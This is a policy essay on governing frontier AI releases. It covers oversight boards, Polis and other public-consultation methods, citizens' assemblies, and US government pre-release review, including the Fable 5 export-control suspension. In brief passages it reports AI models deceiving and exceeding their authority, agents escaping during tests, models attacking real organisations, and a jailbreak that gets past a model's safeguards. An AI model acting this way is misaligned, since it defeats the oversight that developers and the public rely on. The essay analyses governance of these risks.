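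A board's standards matter as much as its members. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Nossel complains that Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave is about "vibes, not rights". Yoshino and Lemos add that it has no enforcement mechanism. A board could more easily enforce a measurable limit on how often outside testers get past a model's safeguards than a hope that the model will be wise.

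### Whether such a board could judge a model before release

A board reviewing a model before release would work from the model itself, test records and descriptions of dangerous abilities, most of them secret, whereas a board that reviews social media posts usually works with evidence anyone can read. The members could not examine all this material themselves, but they could rely on specialists who do. METR's embedded evaluators at Anthropic already see much of it, though Anthropic would have to relax its confidentiality terms before they could brief a board.

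Secrecy also makes it harder for the board to explain its decisions. It can describe a removed post in its ruling, but it should not publish a method of getting a model to design a weapon. Often it could instead report that a filter had let through 20 of 100 harmful requests, without publishing the requests. Members would occasionally have to ask the public to trust them, and the public would have more reason to do so if the company had not picked the members.

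Convening a board in time is a harder problem. Under the bylaws that Schuett and colleagues quote, Meta's Oversight Board must give its members at least eight weeks' notice of an in-person meeting. If a board with this rule had called an in-person meeting on the day OpenAI confirmed that it was shelving GPT-6.1, OpenAI would have launched GPT-6.2 before the members met. The bylaws allow remote meetings at two days' notice, which is quick enough, but members who first heard of a model two days earlier could do little more than approve the company's summary.

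Schuett and colleagues mention that an ethics board could have a permanent "deployment committee". A few of its members could follow each model from early training, so they would need only the latest results when the company proposed a launch. They would have to spend much more time on the job than the members of Axon's council spent on theirs. The workload would be manageable, because even a busy developer makes far fewer major release decisions than Meta makes decisions about posts. OpenAI made four major release decisions between early September and mid-November 2026.

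Some release mistakes are also harder to undo than content moderation mistakes. If Meta wrongly removes a post, the Board can restore it later, although the author loses some readers in the meantime. Similarly, a release board might let a developer launch a model on its own servers and review the launch afterwards. Nobody can recall published weights, so the contract should require the board's explicit approval before publication.

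The Board's main external standard, international human rights law, would help in judging some releases, such as a model that lets police identify demonstrators. It doesn't specify what chance of a biological attack is acceptable in return for faster medical research. Somebody else, perhaps citizens chosen by lot, would have to set a limit beforehand. The board could then interpret that limit and apply it to particular models, as a court applies a statute.

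A developer's own safety framework could serve as the standard until then, but only if the developer could not rewrite it after losing a case. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks both let the developer relax its rules in response to a competitor, so a board enforcing either one as written would have to allow this once it had confirmed that the competitor's model was really as dangerous.

Schuett and colleagues suggest that one outside body might contract with several developers, mainly to build expertise and save money. Such a body would also know when one developer was about to release a model with an ability that another had decided to hold back, and could ask the first why it had decided differently. The companies would worry about leaks, and competition authorities might object to a body that could coordinate rivals' launches.

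Meta's Oversight Board has started to examine other companies' AI systems. Its study of censorship, which Nossel discussed on a podcast from The Verge, includes systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Board can study released systems without a contract, but it would need the developer's consent to judge a model before launch, unless a law made consent unnecessary.

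## Asking the public

An oversight board can apply a limit on risk to a particular model, but its members have no special authority to decide how much risk everyone else should accept. Some developers have asked the public what it wants from AI models, mostly by one of four methods. In an open comment period, the developer publishes a draft and anyone may respond. In opinion mapping, people vote on one another's statements online, and software looks for groups with similar views and for common ground. A survey puts the same questions to a chosen sample. A deliberative poll surveys the sample twice, and participants learn about the subject and discuss it in between.

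### Open comment: Microsoft's code of conduct

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft AI, the part of Microsoft that trains its MAI models, published a draft code of conduct for those models and gave the public six weeks to comment. The draft runs to 37 pages (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It requires the models to refuse to help with biological weapons or offensive hacking, and to let people interrupt, correct or shut them down. Neither the businesses that build products on the models nor the people who use them can override these rules.

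Microsoft asked for help with "the hard parts" of its code of conduct, according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. It asked how to make "human flourishing" more concrete, where the language was "too loose to evaluate", and how the code should deal with several AI agents acting together. Most people have some view of what it means to flourish, but someone who has tried to test a model can much more easily spot a rule that is too vague to test.

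People choose for themselves whether to respond to an open comment period, and those who read 37 pages and write a reply are likely to be researchers, companies and campaigners rather than hospital patients. Microsoft partly made up for this by holding focus groups with members of the public while it was preparing the draft, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). The number of comments on each side is also a poor guide to public opinion, since one campaign can send thousands of identical messages. But a single good comment can expose a defect, whoever wrote it, so open comment periods are better for finding faults in a text than for measuring what people want.

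Microsoft was not yet using the draft to train models. It planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year and use it to guide development from 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *Microsoft AI Releases Draft Code Of Conduct For MAI Models* (2026). Commenters could therefore try to change the rules before Microsoft used them to develop any model. OpenAI's well-being council had no such chance with Adult Mode, which Altman had already announced. Microsoft still decides which comments to accept, and it asked how its models should behave, not when to release them.

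### How opinion mapping finds common ground

Polis, an open-source program from 2012, is the best-known tool for opinion mapping. Taiwan used it to consult the public on how to regulate Uber, and in 2018 a German political movement called Aufstehen attracted 33,547 participants to a single Polis exercise. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) analysed 119 Polis exercises and described how the program works.

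1. The organiser writes some opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can also add statements of their own, of up to 140 characters, but cannot reply to anyone directly.
2. The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Many cells are empty because few people vote on everything, so Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement.
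3. The program reduces the table to a flat map, on which people who voted alike are close together.
4. It divides the people on the map into between two and five groups.
5. It ranks the statements by how much agreement they have across all the groups.

For the ranking, Polis estimates how likely a random member of each group is to agree with a statement, and multiplies the estimates for all the groups:

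Agreement in one group = (agrees + 1) ÷ (votes + 2)

The added 1 and 2 keep a few votes from having too much effect on the estimate. If nobody in a group has voted on a statement, the estimate is one half, and if one person has voted and agreed, it is two thirds instead of 100%.

Suppose a developer uses Polis to ask the public about releases, and Polis sorts the participants into a large group and a small one. On each of two statements, the large group casts 98 votes and the small group casts 18.

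| Statement | Large group | Small group | Score | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release every model as soon as it is finished | 88 agree: 89 ÷ 100 = 0.89 | 3 agree: 4 ÷ 20 = 0.20 | 0.89 × 0.20 = 0.18 | 91 of 116 |
| Let hospitals use a new model first | 64 agree: 65 ÷ 100 = 0.65 | 12 agree: 13 ÷ 20 = 0.65 | 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42 | 76 of 116 |

Immediate release would win a simple vote by 91 to 76. Polis ranks it well below the statement about hospitals because the small group strongly opposes it. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains Polis, intends this. Its *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the measure should counter the "tyranny of the majority", and that one small group united in opposition can keep a statement from scoring high.

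The result depends heavily on how the program draws the groups. If it had put all these people in one group, immediate release would have scored 92 ÷ 118, or 0.78, and the hospital statement 77 ÷ 118, or 0.65, which reverses their ranking. The number of groups also affects the score. A statement that 80% of every group supports scores about 0.64 with two groups but only 0.33 with five, so scores from exercises with different numbers of groups aren't comparable.

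Gelauff found that the votes alone are not enough to reproduce the groups Polis reports, because the program starts each round of calculation from the result of the previous one. The final map is the program's latest result when the organiser exported the data, and other maps of the same opinions may be just as good. He advises organisers to run their own analysis after voting closes. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) adds that the mapping technique was not designed for yes-or-no data and that Polis may put some people in a group whose typical member has very different opinions from theirs.

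Organisers also shape the outcome by choosing the opening statements, deciding which new statements to reject and controlling who hears about the exercise. A developer that ran its own Polis exercise would have all these powers. It could limit suspicion by publishing the votes and its reasons for rejecting statements, so that others could redo the analysis.

For release decisions, the greater difficulty is that Polis is designed to find statements most people can accept. If people are deeply divided over whether to publish a model's weights, statements on both sides will score badly, and something uncontroversial will rank highest. The developer will learn that there is a dispute and who is on each side, which is useful, but it will still have to decide.

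### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used Polis to write rules for a language model. Anthropic already trained its models with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns to prefer answers that fit a written list of principles, called a constitution. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* describes this method as a direct way for the public to steer a model's behaviour, because the principles are in ordinary language.

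Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the exercise in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They first screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, because such people had given poor answers in a trial run. The sample therefore represented Americans who had heard of the technology.

The organisers supplied 21 opening statements, and participants had to vote on 30 before they could add their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per person. The organisers removed statements that were duplicates, nonsensical, offensive or, in their view, irrelevant, which left 275. They had to judge relevance by what a constitution could do, so they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. By the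 same standard, they would presumably have removed a statement that Anthropic should wait for outside tests before releasing a model.

To decide how many statements to keep, the organisers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and took the public's highest-scoring statements until they had 95 too. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723, which a statement could reach with 85% agreement in each of the two groups Polis had identified. The cut-off was strict, but it depended on the length of Anthropic's constitution, and a longer one would have let in more of the public's ideas.

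About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public emphasized objectivity and accessible answers more, including accessibility for people with disabilities, and its principles more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two did about equally well in language and mathematics, scoring 72.3% and 72.4% on one standard test. On a test of social stereotypes, the model with the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability.

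The public's model also behaved in some unexpected ways. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. But it declined to give an opinion on political questions more often. As a result, its answers matched Americans' views slightly less well, by two to three percentage points for every political group, even though members of the public had chosen its rules.

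*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring weakens this objection, since a statement that only the larger group supported would have failed. But the scoring protects only minorities big and distinct enough for Polis to identify as a group, and Polis identified just two groups among a thousand people, so most minorities were not protected this way. People with disabilities still got a principle of their own, because other participants supported it.

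Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how faithfully the model in the experiment followed each principle, and *C3AI* (2025) noted more than a year later that nobody had yet investigated this. The participants also did not decide what the model should do when two principles conflict, for example when a complete answer would help one person and endanger another. Such conflicts are common in release decisions.

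The exercise had a small effect on Anthropic's products. When the company introduced its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it reported adding one principle from the exercise, on accessibility for people with disabilities. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who works on citizens' assemblies, complains that the new constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 came from a small internal team, with input from Claude and a handful of outside experts but not from the public. She thinks the exercise had already proved that public input can work, and that Anthropic lacked only the will to use it.

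### Surveys of how a model should behave

People often find it easier to compare answers than to write a principle. A developer can show them a question, such as a teenager's request for a crash diet, with several possible answers, and ask which is best and why. If most people prefer a different answer from the one the developer's rules favor, the developer may need to change a rule.

OpenAI used this method for its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In August 2025 the company reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank answers and had compared their preferences with the Spec. It found that they mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI decided what to do. It changed some passages, largely to make them clearer, but rejected or postponed other changes. For instance, it remained cautious about letting its models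 write political content for particular audiences, because of the danger of mass persuasion.

The method lets participants judge actual answers without needing to know how a model works. But the developer chooses the questions and the possible answers, so participants can't pick an answer the developer left out. The developer also can't use participants' judgments of how a model responds to a teenager to decide whether to delay that model's release by a month.

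A large sample does not solve these problems. Landemore describes a 2025 exercise in which Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for. Anthropic reached 80 times as many people as in the constitution exercise, and did so in a single week. But because the exercise included only Claude users, it missed people who avoid AI or can't afford it, although they could be harmed by it too.

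### Deliberative polls: Meta's community forums

Surveys record what people think before they have had much reason to consider the question. A deliberative poll is designed to show what they would think if they knew more. The organisers survey a representative sample and give its members balanced briefing material. The members then discuss the subject in small groups and question experts before answering the original survey again.

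Suppose 40% of participants support letting a chatbot remember private conversations before a briefing and discussion, and 55% support it afterwards. If support in a similar group that did not take part rises from 40% to 44% over the same period, perhaps because of something in the news, about 11 of the 15 points probably come from the briefing and discussion. The organisers can also ask people for their reasons, which helps a developer that could address their concerns in another way.

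Meta held its first community forum in 2022 with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries met in small online groups to discuss harassment in Meta's virtual reality products. In 2023 and 2024 Meta held two forums on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 people from several countries. Participants considered how open a chatbot should be with users, how it should treat cultural differences, and how long it should keep data.

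According to Landemore, the forums proved that public deliberation can work on a large scale. The number of countries involved is perhaps most encouraging, since a release can harm people anywhere. But she also calls the AI forums "one-off pilots measuring sentiment" and wants Meta to turn them into a permanent institution. A permanent forum could revisit a question later, whether or not Meta had acted on its views.

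### Behaviour, not release

No frontier developer is known to have let the public decide whether to release a model. Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have asked the public how models should behave, and Meta also asked about the handling of data. OpenAI's earlier programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, paid ten teams in 2023 to develop ways of gathering public opinion. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have supported.

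A developer has practical reasons to ask the public about a model's behaviour rather than its release. It can put a principle into a constitution, train on it, and still apply it to the next model. A release decision is about one model at one time, depends partly on secret test results, and may be out of date before a public consultation ends. But the developer also gives up less when it asks about behaviour. Having to delay a release by three months could hurt its business far more than having to make its chatbot respectful.

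Rules about behaviour can still affect releases. Under Microsoft's draft code, a model must not resist being shut down. If Microsoft released a model that did resist, anyone could point to the rule the model had broken. Whether the rule would stop a launch depends on how Microsoft treats the code. If a developer promised not to release any model that failed a test of certain rules, public views on those rules would have some influence over releases.

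### An assembly on the pace of AI

A citizens' assembly takes longer than a deliberative poll and usually ends with recommendations its members have agreed on. The organisers choose members by lot, as courts choose jurors, and adjust the selection so that the assembly resembles the population. France's climate convention, for example, brought together 150 people for seven weekends and produced 149 proposals, according to *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*.

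In September 2026, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, proposed such an assembly to deal with the race between developers. Eleven days earlier, Amodei had called for slower progress and Altman had agreed. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) argues that the race will continue even if the chief executives are sincere, because neither company can be sure its rivals will slow down. The governments of the United States and China have the same problem with each other.

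Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, so a hunter will leave only if he expects someone else to leave.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a developer must trust its rival before it slows down. Suppose slowing down is worth 4 units to the developer if its rival also slows down, and nothing if the rival races ahead. Racing is worth 3 units whatever the rival does. The developer should then slow down only if it thinks the rival is more than 75% likely to do the same, because 75% of 4 is 3. A developer that puts the chance at 60% will race, even though both would be better off if both slowed down.

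According to Landemore and Tang, developers need assurance more than coercion. Assurance requires both verification and a witness that all sides find credible. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI could do some of the verifying. But the companies chose those evaluators and set the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so the evaluators' reports are unlikely to reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang want an assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity and is independent of both developers and national governments.

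The argument depends on whether the race is a stag hunt. If a developer would gain 5 units by racing while its rival slowed down, it would do better to race whatever the rival did, and assurance would not help. Landemore and Tang reply that a lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. Anyone who believes this has a good reason to slow down. But a government that expects a lead in AI to bring lasting military superiority may think the risk worth taking, in which case coercion would be necessary after all.

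Landemore had set out a broader plan in August for producing a constitution for AI in three stages. First, companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta would use their AI models to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from the technology, and would draft a text within months. Next, people from around the world would discuss the draft online, with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies would feed into a global one, which could approve, amend or replace the text. If time ran short, there would at least be a draft from the first stage.

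*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) called for a mainly in-person process. Landemore now thinks that process may be too slow to come first. The faster version relies on AI models to combine people's answers. Landemore acknowledges that the models could distort those answers, and cites an investigation by The Economist in which the values reflected in 25 leading models' answers were often more extreme than those of the average person in any of 88 countries. The faster version would also depend on the companies whose power the constitution is supposed to limit.

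### A council that chooses constitutions

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a smaller body with more direct power, a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans. Members would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three model constitutions but not write any. Developers, research organisations and any member of the public with 100,000 signatures could submit candidate constitutions.

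The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI, would check the candidates and report on how models trained under each one performed. The three constitutions would then apply for two years. If new capabilities made one of them inadequate, CAISI could call the council back and suggest amendments. A developer could ignore the council's choice, but then it could not win federal contracts that require one of the three. Frazier expects few developers to refuse such profitable business, and expects many private customers to want the same standard.

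A weak point in Frazier's argument is his view that constitutions are very effective at controlling what models do. In the months after he wrote this, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had attacked real organisations during tests, which no company's rules for its models would have allowed. Who chose a rule matters less if models break it under pressure. The council would need CAISI to test whether models follow the constitutions, and contracts would have to depend on the result.

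### How the two bodies would work in practice

A lottery prevents companies from choosing sympathetic members, but it does not guarantee that a small body includes every group. In a purely random lottery, a group making up 1% of the population would have about a 37% chance of having nobody among 100 members (0.99^100). Organisers can reserve places for particular groups, but they then have to decide which groups matter. Frazier's council would also exclude everyone outside the United States, although people in other countries would use the same models. A global assembly of 100 chosen by lottery would include about four Americans, which is fair to the rest of the world but might make the US government less willing to listen.

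Some critics reject the idea behind the lottery. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* traces it to what the political theorist Hanna Pitkin called descriptive representation, in which a small body represents the public because it resembles the public. The essay suggests that this may appeal both to sincere engineers and to people with more selfish motives. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* recommends paying more attention to lasting publics and how they shape what people do together. A trade union, for instance, can press a company for years, long after an assembly would have disbanded. This is a strong objection to relying on assemblies alone, but a developer can listen to both assemblies and lasting publics.

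**Briefing.** Three months is generous, but Frazier wants experts in government and industry to compile the training material. The developers would thus help educate the people who choose between their constitutions. CAISI would vet the material, which should catch errors, but omitted risks are harder to notice. Letting the industry's critics write part of the briefing would be a simple improvement. A global assembly would have the same problem, with briefings in many more languages.

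**Secrecy.** Frazier's council could do nearly all of its work in public, because a constitution contains no trade secrets or instructions for an attack. An assembly that oversaw the pace of AI would find it harder to work in public, because it would need results that a developer keeps from competitors to know whether that developer had slowed down. METR's embedded team at Anthropic can't share such results even with its own colleagues. The assembly could accept the evaluators' conclusions without seeing the evidence, but its assurance would then be only as reliable as the evaluators, and Landemore and Tang don't think a rival would trust them.

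Neither body would have time to judge each model before its release. Meeting on seven weekends in a row takes more than six weeks, and OpenAI took only seven weeks to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and launch GPT-6.2. A council that chooses a constitution every two years doesn't have to keep up with launches. An assembly on the pace of AI could also set a general limit, but it would have to meet again when that limit went out of date.

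Frazier's council could sanction only developers that want federal contracts, and only as long as the government kept the rule. Landemore compares her global constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have invoked for decades. She suggests those who refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or favourable deals on chips. Governments, including those now racing to develop AI, would have to impose these penalties.

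Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants to give citizens' assemblies a place in international AI governance. It has published recommendations for the next UN dialogue on the subject, in July 2026. An invitation from the UN would give an assembly official standing, but developers still would not have to follow the assembly's advice.

### Questions the public can answer

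A public vote can answer questions of value but can't establish facts about a model. Anthropic's experiment separated the two sensibly. Participants chose objectivity as a value, and the model then used evidence to answer the question about the moon landing, regardless of what participants believed.

Release decisions usually mix the two kinds of question. An assembly that has to answer both at once will probably spend most of its time on the facts, where its members can contribute least.

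Organisers can avoid this by asking conditional questions. In January, they could ask an assembly what a developer should do with a model that finds security flaws if 1 in 100 harmful requests gets past its filter, and what it should do if 20 in 100 do. The members might accept paid access in the first case, provided that hospitals have had two months to repair their systems, and allow only vetted customers in the second. If testers find in June that 20 in 100 get through, the developer already has the assembly's answer, without having to wait for the members to meet or show them the secret results.

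*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* makes a similar suggestion for emergencies. Officials may have to respond within hours, but an assembly could set limits in advance on what they may do and examine afterwards whether they acted legitimately. An assembly could not have worked out how OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, but it could reasonably have judged whether a company warned by its own employees should have kept the tests running to meet a launch date.

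Answers given in advance can't cover every danger. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it was deceptive and exceeded its authority. None of OpenAI's published thresholds covered these problems, and an assembly that had met in January might not have thought of them either. It would be wise to also ask the members what a developer should do when tests reveal a serious problem nobody foresaw. "Wait" is a good answer, and people can give it without a technical education.

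### Whether consultation is only publicity

Critics suspect that developers consult the public mainly to look responsible. The developer chooses the subject, the participants and the date, and can use a flattering result and ignore any other. Consulting the public on how polite a chatbot should be may also distract attention from the decision to launch it. Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam warn in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* that online platforms can engage people without giving them real influence unless institutions commit to acting on that engagement.

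There is some evidence for their view. Anthropic consulted about 1,000 Americans in 2023 but wrote its 2026 constitution without public input. Microsoft announced its consultation two days after Amodei called for a slower pace, when caution would bring good publicity. The timing is weak evidence, though, because Microsoft must have started its 37-page draft and focus groups well before Amodei's call.

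Developers can reply that even a consultation with mixed motives can improve a model. Anthropic's experiment produced a model with less bias and no loss of ability, and Huang and colleagues published the participants' votes, so others can check whether the votes were used fairly. If a company publicizes what people asked for and then does something else, journalists and competitors can also point that out.

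This reply is convincing only when outsiders can see what the developer did with the public's views. Before asking for those views, a developer should therefore say which decisions they could change. Afterwards, it should publish the answers, the changes it made and its reasons for rejecting other suggestions. Microsoft has published its September draft, so anyone will be able to compare it with the revised version. If the company also publishes the comments, readers will be able to see which ones it ignored.

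## Government review before release

Unlike a citizens' assembly, a government acting within the law can order a developer to switch a model off and punish it for refusing. Its officials can test the model against secret knowledge that no private evaluator may see, such as how foreign intelligence services break into power grids. Officials of an elected government can also claim to act for the public, which METR and Anthropic's trustees can't.

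These powers also make a government more dangerous than an outside evaluator or council. Officials answer to politicians, who may want to protect a national industry, punish a company that has criticised them, or keep a model's abilities for their own spies. When officials work in secret, hardly anyone can tell whether they delayed a release because the model was unsafe or for one of these reasons.

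### Early access, advice and permission

A government agency that has only early access to a model can use the time before launch to repair its own systems, but it cannot block the launch. It may also advise the developer to wait, but the developer can decline. If the law requires the agency's permission, the agency can block the launch, and an understaffed agency can delay it simply by not answering.

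Unlike a private adviser, a government can in practice get much of the effect of a veto without having one. A company that rejects the government's advice has to consider what else the government could do to it, such as cancelling contracts or using a law written for another purpose.

### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after rejecting a stronger version. According to The Next Web, the earlier draft would have required a 90-day review and given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. Trump cancelled the signing ceremony on 21 May because he feared the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology".

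The final text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. It has three parts:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides this after consulting other officials. The decision depends on the model's ability to attack or defend computer systems, which agencies measure with a classified benchmark.
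2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, with protection for the developer's secrets.
3. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners", who receive the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period comes before the release to trusted partners, not before the public launch. If a developer planned to release a model to its partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September. Fortune (2026) and other outlets described the period more loosely as coming before a "broader release".

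On paper, this part of the order provides early access and an opportunity for advice. It does not authorise a compulsory licence or any other requirement to get permission. The order also gives the government no power to stop a launch when the 30 days end, and gives nobody a right they could enforce against the government in court.

The order is narrow because it covers models only on the basis of their cyber abilities. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was deceptive and exceeded its authority, but neither fault would have made it a covered model. The order would also have done little about the attack on Hugging Face, because the 30 days would never have started for a model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

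The hospital patient might still benefit, because a separate part of the order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the review could miss a dangerous model if a major developer refused to take part, the agencies defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short. Collecting sensitive details about many developers' models in federal systems would also give attackers an attractive target. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) was more concerned that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the voluntary arrangements, a concern that soon proved reasonable.

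### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a government directive about two of its models. Claude Fable 5 was available to the public. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and only selected customers could use it.

The directive relied on export controls, not the executive order. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick had sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* identifies the legal basis as a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Before the letter became public, Just Security had pointed to the same Act and noted that the department had fairly regularly used such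 letters to restrict semiconductor sales to China. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The export rule applied only to foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including American customers.

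Anthropic objected the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards. As far as it could tell, the method was to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The company found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. It warned that if recalling a model over such a narrow weakness became the general standard, nearly all launches in the industry would stop.

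The government gave a different account to Congress. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, would neither confirm nor deny a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about the models' safeguards. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global. He said the decision came from the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that such evaluations were the job of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body.

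Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the jailbreak sound trivial, and officials may have known something they could not disclose. An outsider can't judge between their accounts without the evidence. But the episode shows that giving the government early access doesn't protect a developer from a later ban. Anthropic had worked with the US government and others to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and the government still acted against the model.

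The legal basis was also open to challenge. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, the letter required a licence for the models themselves, although only a model's answers clearly reach a user. If the department was really concerned about answers Fable might give in future, it had another problem, because its own export office had said that potential access does not count as a release. Anthropic complied without waiting for a court to settle these questions.

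Accounts of how long the suspension lasted differ slightly. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on 30 June and customers regained access on 1 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) gives 18 days, counting to the end of the controls, and the total is 19 if counted until access returned. The "two-week government standoff" in the title of Bove's article (2026) is a round figure. A select group of government-approved organisations regained access to Mythos 5 about a week before everyone else regained access to Fable.

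Anthropic repeated that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, under a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The directive was based on a statute, but Anthropic received no published standard and no written reasons that it could answer.

### The gated rollout of GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of partners at first. According to the article, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

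OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it began a limited preview with about 20 companies, and it planned to release the model to the public about two weeks later, on 9 July (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). The government had already had a month to study the plans and the model's abilities, including in meetings between Altman and the White House in early June.

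No legal order is known to have required the restriction, and OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary. But accounts of the government's role differ. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each company's participation, which OpenAI had not expected. If OpenAI needed that approval, it came close to needing the government's permission to release the model, rather than just keeping the government informed.

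OpenAI was only formally free to refuse. Thirteen days earlier, the government had forced its closest rival to withdraw its best model, as everyone at OpenAI would have known. The company said it agreed because doing so was the strongest path to a broad release within weeks, which suggests it thought refusing would take longer.

OpenAI also argued that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps good tools from users and from the people who defend computer systems. The company had commercial reasons to say so. Its own test results were more favourable than the restriction implied. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, found bugs in two web browsers but did not build a complete working attack under the conditions tested. OpenAI's objection is hard to assess because the government has not published any findings showing whether the wait prevented harm.

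### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by their deadline of 1 August. The White House then declined to say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

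There are good security reasons for some of this secrecy. If the NSA published its benchmark, hostile governments would learn which kinds of attack American officials consider most dangerous, and perhaps which ones they can't yet stop. A developer could also train a model to stay just below the threshold. A Semafor columnist argued that the reviews mainly give the government a head start on what is coming. He wrote that this could help with both attack and defence, and that any government would want to keep it private. He accepted that a secret process does not inspire confidence, but thought critics were wrong to suspect the government of hiding a reliable safety test, because nobody has one yet.

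The Semafor columnist's argument is persuasive about the tests but doesn't apply to the rules around them. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that pre-release review of models with advanced cyber abilities is reasonable. She notes that the government has controlled exports of encryption and computing hardware for decades by publishing thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Companies could work out their obligations without learning any secrets. Officials could similarly publish a list of the kinds of AI ability that lead to a review.

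De Mooy wants the government to state how it decides which models are covered, how long a review can last, how it chooses the organisations with early access, how a developer can appeal, and what the public will learn. If the time runs out, the developer should be free to release the model unless the government cites a legal power to keep restricting it and gives its reasons. This would prevent the government from delaying a release by not responding. It would also put pressure on an overworked agency to let a doubtful model through, so the rule is safe only if the agency has enough staff to finish reviews on time.

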